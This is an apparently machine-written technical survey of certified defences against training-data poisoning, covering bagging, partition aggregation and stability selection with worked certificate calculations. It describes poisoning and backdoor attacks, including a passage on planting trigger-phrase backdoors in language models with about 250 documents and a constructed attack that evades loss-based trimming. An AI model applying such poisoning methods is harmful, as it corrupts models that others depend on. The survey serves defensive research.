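# Certified robustness of subsample-aggregation defences against training data poisoning

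## Data poisoning, models trained on subsamples, and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts, deletes or alters some of the training examples, which makes the trained model behave differently from one trained on clean data. Subsample aggregation is one family of defences, in which the defender trains many base models, each on a part of the data, and combines their outputs by majority vote for labels or by a median or trimmed average for numbers. If the parts are small, a handful of bad examples ends up in the training data of only a few base models, and the others outvote them.

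For several of these methods, the defender can use the vote counts to calculate a number r and prove that no change to r or fewer training examples could have altered a particular output. This proof is called a certificate, and the largest r it covers is the output's certified radius. The radius depends first of all on how many base models a single bad example can affect.

### How an attacker poisons a training set

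Insertion is usually the easiest attack, since many systems collect their data from the public. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can only add examples. They point out that anyone with an account can submit a product review, whereas altering stored records would require breaking into the system. Other threat models also let the attacker delete or alter examples. A label flip is an alteration that changes only an example's label, such as relabelling a photograph of a dog as "cat".

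Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims. An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's overall error rate, while a targeted attack tries to make it fail on particular inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses this division in its survey of the field. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) gave an early example of each. One attack made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, and a focused attack kept victims from receiving specific emails. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the method as filling spam with words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and discards legitimate messages.

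In a backdoor attack, poisoned examples train the model to react to a trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a small patch in an image. The attack takes effect later, when an input contains the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the attack.

Very little poison can be enough for this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training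 text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Certificates also count examples, so the result provides a rough yardstick for them. A certified radius of 10, for example, would not cover an attack of this size. Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data survived a clean post-training pipeline.

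Certificates assume the worst about everything except the size of the attack. They assume the attacker knows the data, the training algorithm and its settings. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) states the harshest assumption, that the attacker completely controls a base model's output once anything in that model's training data changes. Real base models are seldom so fragile, but the assumption means the proof does not depend on how a neural network learns, so the same certificate works for any learning algorithm.

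### Why small subsamples stay clean

Suppose a fraction e of the training set is poisoned, and a base model trains on k examples drawn at random. Each example is clean with probability 1 − e, so all k are clean with probability about (1 − e)^k.

Suppose k = 100 and the training set has 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which many of these methods are first tested. If 60 examples are poisoned, e is 0.1% and the probability that a subsample contains no poison is 0.999^100, or about 0.90, so about nine in ten base models are trained without poison. If 600 are poisoned, e is 1% and the probability drops to 0.37, so the clean models are a minority. Under the worst-case assumption, a majority vote needs more than half of the base models to be clean, even when all the clean ones agree. This requires k to stay below about 0.69/e, which is roughly 690 examples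 at 0.1% poison and 69 at 1%.

When the subsample is half of a small dataset, with 1,000 examples, 10 of them bad, and k = 500, the poison rate is again 1%, but the chance that a subsample contains no bad examples comes out at 0.99^500, or about 0.007. The true figure is even lower, about 0.0009, because the formula treats the draws as independent, and they are not when half of the dataset is sampled without replacement. Each bad example lands in a given half-sample with probability one half, so m bad examples all miss it with probability of about 1 in 2^m. One bad example therefore reaches half of the base models, and two reach about three quarters. With subsamples of 100 from 60,000, one bad example reaches only about one base model in 600.

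The robustness of these methods depends mostly on the size of the subsample, so methods that look similar can differ greatly. Werner (2021) notes in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* that stability selection, a statistical method for choosing variables, uses subsamples of about half the data.

Bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), the oldest method in the family, gives weaker protection against poisoning. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, drew N examples at random with replacement from a dataset of N, trained a model on them, repeated the procedure (50 times for classification trees) and had the models vote. The aim was accuracy, not security. Decision trees can change a great deal when their training data change slightly, and voting reduces the effect of this variation. On the paper's datasets, the error rate fell by between 6% and 77%.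 But any given example appears in about 63% of the full-size resamples, so a single poisoned example reaches most of the base models.

A model whose training data includes one bad example may still answer correctly, and bagging can help in practice without any proof. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poison is a kind of outlier. Earlier work had shown that bagging weakens the influence of outliers, especially if the sampler draws the most outlying examples less often. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a detector of web intrusions, and described the results as preliminary but very promising. They offered no certificate, however, and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, observe that when a defence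 rests on experiments alone, strong attacks designed around it often break it.

Two groups working at the same time introduced certificates for voting ensembles in 2020. Jia and colleagues kept the random draws but allowed them to be much smaller than the dataset. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) instead splits the data into disjoint parts, or shards, so that an inserted or deleted example affects exactly one base model. Whether most random subsamples are free of poison depends on the subsample size k as well as the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned. At 1% poison and k = 100, about 63% of subsamples contain at least one poisoned example. Jia and colleagues overlook k when they explain why bagging works, remarking that most subsamples contain no poisoned examples if these are a minority of the dataset. Their theorem does not depend on this remark.

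### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers on poisoning use "certified" and "robust" for at least three different promises.

A certificate for a single output guarantees that training on any dataset within r changes of the defender's would give the same answer on that input. The defender's data need not be clean, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress for methods that vote over shards in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If an attacker has already inserted r or fewer bad examples, the original clean dataset is within r changes of the defender's, so the model gives the same answer as it would have if trained on clean data. The certificate doesn't estimate the number of bad examples, so the defender still has to guess it.

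The same scheme covers backdoors. The defender computes the certificate for the input as it arrives, trigger included, and learns that clean training would have led to the same answer for that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on unpoisoned data.

A certificate does not prevent errors that the model would make even if trained on clean data. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Rosenfeld argues that this is still the right promise for decisions such as loans or parole, where the concern is that someone may have tampered with the data to force a particular outcome.

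To account for correctness, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and whose certificates cover a given amount of poison. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and 70 of those 90 outputs have a certified radius of at least 10. Its certified accuracy at 10 poisoned examples is 70%. Some of the ten wrong answers may also have large radii, but they are provably stable mistakes and don't count towards certified accuracy. The 70% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of 10 poisoned examples for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to use one poisoned dataset for all of them. Chen and colleagues show that this way of counting often badly underestimates how many outputs stay unchanged.

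The second promise concerns average accuracy. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a defender who removes outliers and then fits a classifier to the remaining data. They compute an approximate upper limit on the average test loss that any attacker could cause by adding a given fraction of poison. The limit assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error and test error to be close, and that removing outliers has little effect on the clean examples. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, 30% poison could not raise the test error above 7% against an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error to 40%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison was enough to raise the error from 12% to 23%, even against the idealised defender. *Certified Defenses* thus acknowledged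 that much depends on the dataset, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later reported that a small fraction of poison is often enough to break defences of this type.

Even where such a limit holds, a targeted attacker can still succeed. An error rate of at most 7% can include any particular input, and an attacker may care about only one. A per-output certificate addresses this by guaranteeing individual outputs, and it needs no assumption about where the data came from. Until the votes are counted, though, there is no guarantee of how many outputs it will cover.

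The third promise comes from robust statistics. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of n numbers it is 1/n, because a single extreme value can move the mean arbitrarily far, and for the median it is about one half. Below the breakdown point, the estimate stays bounded but may still be far off. Werner gives the example of a regression whose coefficients all remain bounded even though the method has picked the wrong variables.

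A high breakdown point also does not carry over from the base models to their combination. Werner gives the example of 100 base models, each trained on a random resample of 100 examples from a dataset of 200 that contains 90 outliers. Each base model tolerates contamination of up to half its data and has a 0.82 probability of not breaking down. The average of all 100 almost certainly breaks down, because one failed base model is enough to break it. The concept hardly applies to labels, because a vote between "cat" and "dog" cannot produce an arbitrarily large error. Werner shows that on a bounded range the usual definition even ranks the median as less robust than the mean, and takes this as a sign that the definition is wrong for such cases.

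### Counting the poison

Published radii look comparable and often are not. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and the poisoned dataset, meaning the number of examples that appear in one of them but not in the other. An altered example counts twice, once for the original that vanished and once for the new version. Jia and colleagues take the size of the larger dataset and subtract the number of examples that the two have in common, which makes an alteration count once. For a training set of 1,000 examples the two measures give:

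| Attack | Symmetric difference | Larger set minus overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples inserted | 10 | 10 |
| 10 examples deleted | 10 | 10 |
| 10 examples altered, or 10 labels flipped | 20 | 10 |
| 5 examples deleted and 5 others inserted | 10 | 5 |

A certified radius of 9 therefore covers nine insertions under either convention, but only four alterations under the first and nine under the second.

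Some methods assign examples to shards with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes the shard from the example's content. Altering an example can therefore move it to a different shard, which changes both the base model that lost it and the one that gained it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues count each alteration twice and each insertion or deletion once. Where the attacker can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi compute the shard from the example without its label, so a flip stays within one shard and they count it once.

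The papers' definitions of the radius also differ by one. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi report the largest number of changes that cannot alter the output. Ghitu and Wicker, who also use the symmetric difference, define the radius as the smallest number that can, so their radius of 10 corresponds to Levine and Feizi's 9.

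## Stability selection and its trimmed version

Stability selection is a statistical method for finding which of many measured variables matter for an outcome, often in datasets with far more variables than examples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, illustrate it with 115 samples of a bacterium. Each sample records the expression levels of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacterium makes vitamin B2, and the aim is to find which genes influence that rate. Each row of such a dataset is a training example, and each column is a variable.

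### How the method works

Stability selection needs a base algorithm that selects variables. The usual choice is Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and Lasso selects the variables with nonzero coefficients. On its own, it tends to select too many. Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes carried no information about the vitamin. When they tuned the penalty by cross-validation, the standard method, Lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

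Stability selection runs the base algorithm many times:

1. Draw half of the n rows at random, without replacement.
2. Run the base algorithm on this half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat, typically 100 times, and calculate each variable's selection frequency, the share of subsamples in which the algorithm selected it.
4. Keep every variable whose frequency reaches a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

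Some later versions replace the last step with a top-q rule, which keeps the q variables with the highest frequencies. The user then knows in advance how many variables will be selected, whereas with a threshold, noisy data may result in none being selected.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose half-samples because they most closely resemble the full-size resampling used in bagging and take less computing time. Security was not one of their reasons. In the gene data, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out much more clearly in the selection frequencies than in a single Lasso fit.

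The method comes with a theorem that the expected number of irrelevant variables in the final selection is at most v²/((2t − 1)p), where p is the number of variables, v is the average number that the base algorithm selects on a subsample, and t is the threshold, which must exceed one half. With 1,000 variables, a threshold of 0.9 and a base algorithm that selects 28 variables per subsample, the bound is 784/800, or just under one false selection.

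Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the rows are independent draws from a single distribution, that the base algorithm does no worse than random guessing, and that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable. They admit that the last assumption is stronger than they would like. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a variant that draws the half-samples in complementary pairs, with each row in exactly one half of each pair, and proved that the bound holds for any number of pairs, even one. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), the 2011 paper also gave bounds that need neither the interchangeability assumption nor the one about random guessing.

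None of these bounds covers poisoned data, because they limit the expected number of false selections under random sampling, and an attacker's rows are not drawn from the same distribution as the rest.

### Poisoned rows can steer Lasso

A few bad rows can mislead a single Lasso fit. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that learned from the counts of 114 keywords in each of 300 files. They added files to the training data and adjusted them step by step to maximise the detector's error, retraining it each time.

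With less than 5% poison (fewer than 16 added files), the keywords that Lasso ranked highest overlapped with its original choice hardly more than a random set would. At 20% poison (75 added files), the classification error had risen from 2% to 20%. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less damage. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a similar dataset instead of the real training data. Ridge regression, which spreads weight over many variables, was somewhat more robust.

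An attacker can also choose which variables to affect. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, calculated changes to a dataset that push chosen variables into or out of Lasso's selection while leaving the other coefficients nearly unchanged. Their attacker can alter every row, but only by a limited total amount, so the results do not translate into a number of poisoned examples. The attacks in both papers target single fits, not a vote over subsamples.

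### When a vote over subsamples fails

Werner asks how many corrupted rows it takes to break stability selection. The ordinary breakdown point concerns only the size of the coefficients, so he defines a variable selection breakdown point. This is the smallest fraction of rows that an attacker must change to make the algorithm select none of the relevant variables. A second version counts individual cells of the data table instead of rows.

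The breakdown point is always low when measured in cells. An attacker who overwrites the outcome column with zeros destroys every relationship between the variables and the outcome, whatever the algorithm. The data has p + 1 columns, so with 500 variables this attack changes only about 0.2% of the cells. However, it affects every row, so measured in examples it poisons 100% of the data.

This definition of breakdown is also lenient. Stability selection has not broken down if it still selects one of five relevant variables, even alongside four irrelevant ones. An attacker who wants to keep one particular variable out of the selection, or get one in, can succeed with much less disruption than a breakdown.

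For ensembles, Werner adapts an older concept, the resampling breakdown point. This is the smallest fraction of bad rows at which the chance of at least one resample breaking its base model exceeds a chosen tolerance. It is the right measure when the ensemble averages unbounded numbers, because one broken model can make the average arbitrarily wrong.

In his bagging example, with 90 outliers among 200 rows, the average of the 100 base models almost certainly breaks down. A single model trained on the full dataset would not have broken down, since outliers make up only 45% of it, so resampling makes a robust estimator fragile. *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations* (Camponovo, Scaillet and Trojani, 2016) describes the same problem in tests of whether stock returns are predictable. Resamples often contain a larger share of outliers than the original data, and using a robust estimator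 does not solve this.

Stability selection avoids this problem because it averages votes. Each base model either selects a variable or does not, so a broken model can move a selection frequency by at most 1/B, where B is the number of subsamples. In the example, about 18 of the 100 models break. If a relevant variable has a frequency of 0.9 on clean data and the threshold is 0.6, more than 30 models would have to break to remove it, which has a probability of about 0.0015.

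This protection disappears if the ensemble averages coefficients. Werner points to Random Lasso, which weights each variable by its average coefficient over many resamples and then gives priority to the heavily weighted variables in a second round. If one bad row gives an irrelevant variable an enormous coefficient in a single resample, that variable dominates the second round.

Werner's theorem on stability selection generalises the calculation with the 18 broken models. Let c be the breakdown point of the base algorithm and k the number of rows in a subsample. He assumes that a subsample with at least ck bad rows yields a broken model, which selects no relevant variable. The probability of drawing such a subsample follows from n, k and the number of bad rows, and the number of broken models among the B models then has a binomial distribution. Stability selection fails if more than B(f −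 t) models break, where f is the selection frequency of the strongest relevant variable on clean data and t is again the threshold.

Under the top-q rule, a broken model can take a vote from a relevant variable and give one to an irrelevant variable, which in the worst case narrows the gap between their selection frequencies by 2/B. Werner nevertheless recommends this rule because the attacker has to push every relevant variable out of the top q, rather than just below a fixed threshold. By the worst-case count, the top-q rule is safer than a fixed threshold only if that threshold is above the midpoint between the two frequencies. With frequencies of 0.95 and 0.2, the midpoint is 0.575, so the top-q rule tolerates slightly more broken models than a threshold of 0.6 does.

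The theorem guarantees little when the base algorithm is not robust, because one bad row can break such an algorithm and appears in about half of the subsamples. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the algorithm selects a relevant variable in all 100 clean subsamples, which is the best possible case. Stability selection then fails if more than 40 models break. About 50 models are fitted to subsamples that contain the bad row, and the worst-case failure probability is 97%. Under the top-q rule, it is still 46%, even if irrelevant variables never get a vote on clean data.

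A robust base algorithm can tolerate some bad rows in each half-sample. Sparse least trimmed squares, a relative of Lasso, repeatedly refits the model to the rows with the smallest errors. If it ignores the worst quarter of the rows, its breakdown point is about 25%. With 40 bad rows among 200, only about 6% of the 100-row half-samples contain 25 or more of them. With 50 bad rows, 56% do, so the protection ends abruptly near the base algorithm's breakdown point.

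*Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) also uses a robust algorithm inside stability selection for gene data on vitamin B2 production, because earlier work had suggested that the data contain outliers. *Robust Dual-Regularized Variable Selection under Outlier Contamination* (2026) found that, in simulations with outliers, every method tested got worse in high dimensions, although its own new method remained comparatively stable.

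### Dropping the models with the highest loss

Werner's trimmed stability selection tries to remove the broken models before the count. The idea comes from least trimmed squares, which discards badly fitting rows. Werner discards whole models:

1. Draw B subsamples and run the base algorithm on each, recording the selected variables and the fitted coefficients.
2. Calculate each model's in-sample loss, its average error on the rows of its own subsample.
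3. Drop a fixed share of the models, those with the highest losses.
4. Recount the selection frequencies over the remaining models and apply the threshold or the top-q rule as before.

The reasoning is that bad rows lead the algorithm to select the wrong variables, and models using those variables fit poorly. Werner does not use separate validation data for the ranking, because a defender who distrusts the training data has no reason to trust another sample from the same source. Trimmed means, by contrast, discard extreme output values regardless of how well each model fits.

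He works through a case with 100 models, in which the strongest relevant variable lies 0.2 above the threshold. Without trimming, 20 broken models are enough for a failure. Now suppose that the defender drops 20 models. The 80 that remain can absorb 15 broken ones, and the sixteenth causes the failure. How many broken models the attacker needs in total depends on which ones the defender has dropped:

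| Models dropped | Broken models needed for a failure |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| 20, all of them broken | 36 |
| 20, all of them sound | 16 |

(As the theorem is worded, each number should be one higher, because a variable exactly at the threshold still counts as selected.) Trimming thus raises the number the attacker needs by 80% if the loss identifies the broken models perfectly, and lowers it by 20% if the loss identifies the wrong ones.

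Werner tested the method on simulated data with five relevant variables. To contaminate a dataset, he picked rows at random and set the cells of all five relevant variables to zero. The four settings were:

| Rows | Variables | Rows per subsample | Bad rows with non-robust algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 to 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 to 9 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 to 20 |
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 0 to 15 |

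The untrimmed method used 100 subsamples. The trimmed versions dropped between 50% and 95% of the models, and in the two larger settings some started from 1,000 subsamples. The non-robust base algorithms were two forms of boosting, which builds a model in small steps, adding the most useful variable at each step. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) had earlier combined stability selection with boosting. Werner generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings and always kept the top five variables. Five was the true number of relevant variables, which an analyst would not normally know.

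Without trimming, stability selection with boosting almost never returned exactly the five relevant variables once the data contained two bad rows in the two smaller settings, or five in the larger ones. In the smallest setting, this amounts to ten altered cells out of about 1,300.

Trimming helped considerably at low contamination, up to about 12% bad rows in the smallest setting and 7% in the next smallest. With four bad rows among 50 and a strong signal, the untrimmed method missed all the relevant variables about ten times as often as the version that dropped 90% of the models. The trimmed version also found three times as many relevant variables. On clean data, trimming usually made the results worse because it discarded sound models.

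The size of the subsamples explains where the benefit ends. In the smallest setting, each subsample contains 25 of 50 rows. Out of 100 subsamples, on average 50 are clean with one bad row, about 24 with two, 12 with three, 5 with four, and only about 1 with six. A defender who keeps the best ten models can therefore hope for ten clean ones with up to three bad rows. Beyond that, the defender must rely on models that were trained on bad rows but still select some of the right variables. Many of the models did so, which is why the trimmed method did not collapse at six bad rows.

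With sparse least trimmed squares as the base algorithm, trimming reduced performance at low contamination, which the algorithm handles by itself, and helped only when most models were already broken. In one setting it lowered the failure rate from 99% to 89%. Using 1,000 subsamples instead of 100 improved the trimmed results enough to surpass the untrimmed method at low contamination, but required ten times as much computation. Werner concluded in 2022 that the combination might not be worth recommending, and recommended trimming for non-robust algorithms where contamination is likely to be low but not zero. In the 2023 journal version, Werner added a second robust algorithm and found that trimming can improve results for robust algorithms too, depending on the algorithm.

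### Poison that does not raise the loss

The simulated poison is detectable from the loss. The relevant variables have values around 5 and coefficients around 4, so a typical outcome is around 100. The poisoning sets the relevant cells to zero, so the true model predicts an outcome near 0 for a row whose recorded outcome is still around 100. The ordinary noise has a standard deviation below 10. No model can fit both the poisoned and the clean rows well.

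An attacker can choose rows that are easy to fit. Suppose an irrelevant variable is close to zero in all clean rows. The attacker adds two rows in which this variable is 1,000 and the outcome is 10 units higher than the true rule gives. A coefficient of 0.01 on the variable fits both rows and barely changes the predictions for the clean ones. A non-robust base algorithm will tend to select the variable, since nothing else explains the higher outcomes, and the resulting model has about as low a loss as one trained on clean data.

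About three quarters of the half-samples contain at least one of the two rows, so the irrelevant variable reaches a selection frequency of about 0.75 and passes a threshold of 0.6. Four such rows would raise the frequency to about 0.94. Trimming does not help, because the loss does not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones. If the poisoned rows contain less noise than real data, the poisoned models have slightly lower losses, and the defender drops mostly clean models. This attack is not a breakdown in Werner's sense, because the relevant variables are still selected.

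A simple check for extreme values would catch 1,000, but limiting the values does not always prevent such attacks. Xiao and colleagues capped every keyword count at 20, and their poisoned data still made Lasso's choice of keywords close to random.

Werner considers outliers that follow a rule of their own, but treats the case as artificial and otherwise keeps to the standard assumption that outliers have no structure. This assumption is reasonable for faulty sensors and typing errors, but not for an attacker, who can give the poisoned rows whatever structure works best.

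### From a failure probability to a certificate

Werner's failure probability is not a certificate, even without trimming. It depends on how often the relevant variables are selected on clean data, and a defender whose dataset may be poisoned knows neither these frequencies nor which variables are relevant. It also covers only the case in which all relevant variables are lost.

The calculation also assumes "a fixed selection" of bad rows, chosen before the subsamples are drawn at random. This fits an attacker who submits data first and cannot predict the draw. If the software uses a known random seed, the attacker may be able to place the bad rows where they do the most damage. For example, with 100 half-samples of 200 rows, each row appears in 50 subsamples on average, but the most frequent one will usually appear in more than 60.

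A certificate becomes possible once the defender limits how many base models each row can affect. Suppose the defender fixes B subsets by row number, without looking at the rows' contents, and puts each row in at most s of them. If an attacker then alters r rows, at most rs subsets contain an altered row. On every other subset, the base algorithm gets the same data as before and selects the same variables. Each affected subset can add or remove at most one vote for a given variable, so no selection frequency can change by more than rs/B.

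The defender can apply this bound to the observed frequencies, whether or not the data are already poisoned. A selected variable with frequency f stays selected if f − rs/B is at least t. An unselected variable with frequency f stays unselected if f + rs/B is below t. Under the top-q rule, a selected variable stays selected if its frequency exceeds the highest unselected frequency by more than 2rs/B, because one frequency can fall while the other rises.

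The proof requires that each run depend only on its own subset. The defender must therefore rescale the columns and tune the penalty separately within each subset, and fix any random choices in advance. The threshold must also be fixed. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) proposes setting it from the observed selection frequencies, but poison could then move the threshold as well as the votes. The proof also assumes that the attacker alters rows in place. Inserting or deleting a row could renumber the others and so change many subsets. Assigning rows to subsets with a hash function avoids this problem.

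Under this bound, ordinary stability selection cannot certify the variables it selects. If each subset contains k of the n rows, the average row appears in a fraction k/n of the subsets, so s/B is at least k/n, which is one half for half-samples. A single altered row could then lower the frequency of even a unanimously selected variable from 1 to 0.5, which is below the threshold because the theorem on false selections requires one above 0.5. The variant with complementary pairs has s/B of exactly one half, so it has the same problem. Only some exclusions are safe. For example, at a threshold of 0.6, one altered row cannot bring in a variable whose frequency is below 0.1.

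Smaller subsets give larger guarantees. For a dataset of 1,000 rows, a threshold of 0.6 and a variable that every base model selects, the certificate covers the following numbers of altered rows, provided that the defender spreads the rows evenly over the subsets:

| Rows per subset | Share of base models that one row reaches | Altered rows covered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 4 |
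| 50 | 1/20 | 8 |
| 20 | 1/50 | 20 |

The table omits the number of subsets because only the share of them that one row reaches matters. Running more half-samples makes the selection frequencies more precise but no harder to poison.

A certificate of this kind is still possible with trimming by loss, but it is weaker. Altered rows can change the losses of at most rs models. The other models keep their relative order, so each affected model that enters the kept group displaces at most one other, and each that leaves is replaced by at most one. Checking the cases shows that a variable still gains or loses at most rs votes. But its frequency is now calculated over fewer models, so if the defender drops a share g of the B models, the frequency can change by up to rs/((1 − g)B).

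When the gap is 0.2, dropping 20% of 100 models reduces the number of affected models the certificate tolerates from 20 to 16, as in the unfavourable case of Werner's example. Dropping 90% makes the bound ten times as large. Even this weaker bound holds only if the defender ranks the models by in-sample loss. If the defender ranked them by their errors on the rows left out of each subset, one bad row could change the ranking of nearly all of them.

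Small subsets can still control false selections on clean data. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) proves bounds on false positives and false negatives for subsamples of n/L rows, where L can be larger than 2. But a base algorithm with only 20 rows and hundreds of variables to choose from will miss all but the strongest effects. Relevant variables then get fewer votes, which shrinks the certificate because it depends on how far a variable's frequency is above the threshold.

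## Bagging with small random subsamples

A certificate for fixed subsets depends on a strict limit on how many base models each training example can affect. Jia and colleagues turned bagging into a certified defence with a limit that holds only on average. They train each base model on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. If k is small relative to n, each example is used to train about k/n of the models on average.

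### Comparing clean and poisoned subsamples

For a given test input, a label's probability is the chance that a base model trained on a random subsample predicts that label. The ensemble predicts the label with the highest probability. The vote gap is p − q, where p is the highest label probability and q is the second highest.

If an attacker alters r of the n training examples, a subsample from the clean dataset contains none of the r originals with probability s = (1 − r/n)^k. A subsample from the altered dataset avoids all r replacements with the same probability. These untouched subsamples are equally likely under both datasets, so they contribute the same votes before and after the attack. The attacker can influence only the remaining share of the votes, 1 − s.

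In the worst case, every subsample that contains a replaced example voted for the winner before the attack and votes for the runner-up after it. The winner's share falls from p to p − (1 − s), and the runner-up's rises from q to q + (1 − s). The prediction therefore does not change as long as p − q is larger than 2(1 − s).

Jia and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, to prove that nothing worse can happen. Among all tests that accept a given share of outcomes under one distribution, the lemma identifies the one that accepts the smallest share under a second distribution. That test first accepts the outcomes whose probability under the first distribution is highest relative to the second. Here the outcomes are subsamples, and the test accepts a subsample if the base model trained on it votes for the winner. When the attacker only alters examples,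 simple counting gives the same answer. The lemma is more useful when the attacker inserts or deletes examples, because the datasets then differ in size and a shared subsample is no longer equally likely under both.

Solving the condition for r gives the certified radius for altered examples, where ceil means rounding up:

r* = ceil(n(1 − (1 − gap/2)^(1/k)) − 1)

Suppose n = 60,000, k = 100, and 90% of base models vote for one label and 10% for another, so the gap is 0.8. Then 0.6^(1/100) is about 0.9949, and the formula gives 305. With 305 altered examples, 39.9% of subsamples contain at least one of them. The winner therefore keeps at least 50.1% of the votes and the runner-up gets at most 49.9%, but one more altered example could reverse their order.

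Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. With a gap of 1 the formula gives 414, the point just before half of all subsamples contain an altered example. For other subsample sizes, the radii for 60,000 training examples are:

| Examples per subsample (k) | Share of base models that one example reaches | Radius at a gap of 0.8 | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,013 | 1,370 |
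| 100 | 1 in 600 | 305 | 414 |
| 500 | 1 in 120 | 61 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 60 | 30 | 41 |
| 60,000 | 63% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is Breiman's original bagging, which cannot certify an output against even one altered example. In the other rows, the radius is roughly proportional to n/k, so doubling the size of the dataset while keeping k the same roughly doubles the radius.

One advantage of random subsamples over fixed subsets is that two altered examples sometimes land in the same subsample, where the second does no further damage. With a fixed design that puts each example in exactly 1 of every 600 subsets, the defender has to assume that the altered examples all land in different subsets, so a unanimous vote survives only 299 alterations.

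At k = 100 and a gap of 0.8, the certificate covers 353 insertions or 957 deletions, compared with 305 alterations. Deletions are the easiest to withstand because they can remove votes for the winner but cannot create new subsamples that vote for a rival. An attacker who combines all three can do no better than altering alone, so the certificate also covers any mixture of up to 305 changes.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight if nothing is assumed about the learning algorithm. For any r above r*, there is a learner with vote shares that fit the defender's bounds, and a dataset with r poisoned examples, for which the winner loses or ties. (The theorem requires that the bounds on p and q add up to at most 1, that they leave room for the votes of the other labels, and that a negligible rounding term is zero.) The learner in the proof votes for the winner whenever its subsample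 contains an original that the attacker will replace, and for the runner-up whenever it contains a replacement. Real networks rarely behave this way, so real ensembles probably withstand more poisoned examples than the certificate guarantees. Proving this would require knowing more about the learner or the ensemble than the vote shares.

### Estimating the vote from a thousand models

The label probabilities are averages over all possible subsamples, of which there are about 10^478 for MNIST at k = 100. The defender instead trains N models, typically 1,000, and counts their votes. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, turns the counts into a lower bound on p and an upper bound on q. These bounds replace the true values in the formula. If the bounds overlap, the procedure abstains.

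The defender can reuse the same 1,000 models for every test input but must divide the permitted failure probability among all the bounds. Jia and colleagues allow a total of 0.001. With 10,000 test images and ten labels, this leaves one in 100 million for each bound, which makes the bounds conservative. If 900 of 1,000 models vote for one label and 100 for another, the lower bound on p is about 0.84 rather than 0.9, and the radius falls from 305 to about 246. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies robustness to 393 altered examples instead of 414, and a unanimous vote of 100 models certifies robustness to only 241.

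The failure probability means that all the certificates are correct with a probability of at least 99.9%, but only if the attacker does not know the random seed in advance.

The theorem applies to an idealised ensemble of all possible base models, but the defender uses only 1,000 of them. In the worst case for 305 altered examples, the idealised ensemble still gives the original answer, by a vote of 50.1% to 49.9%. A newly trained set of 1,000 models would, in that case, give the other answer nearly half the time.

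Chen and colleagues therefore analyse the finite ensemble itself. They require the defender to fix the subsamples and all random choices in training, because otherwise two runs on the same clean data could disagree. They then record which subsamples contain each example. If the subsamples of more than half of the models each contain at least one of a few examples, an attacker who picks those examples can change any output.

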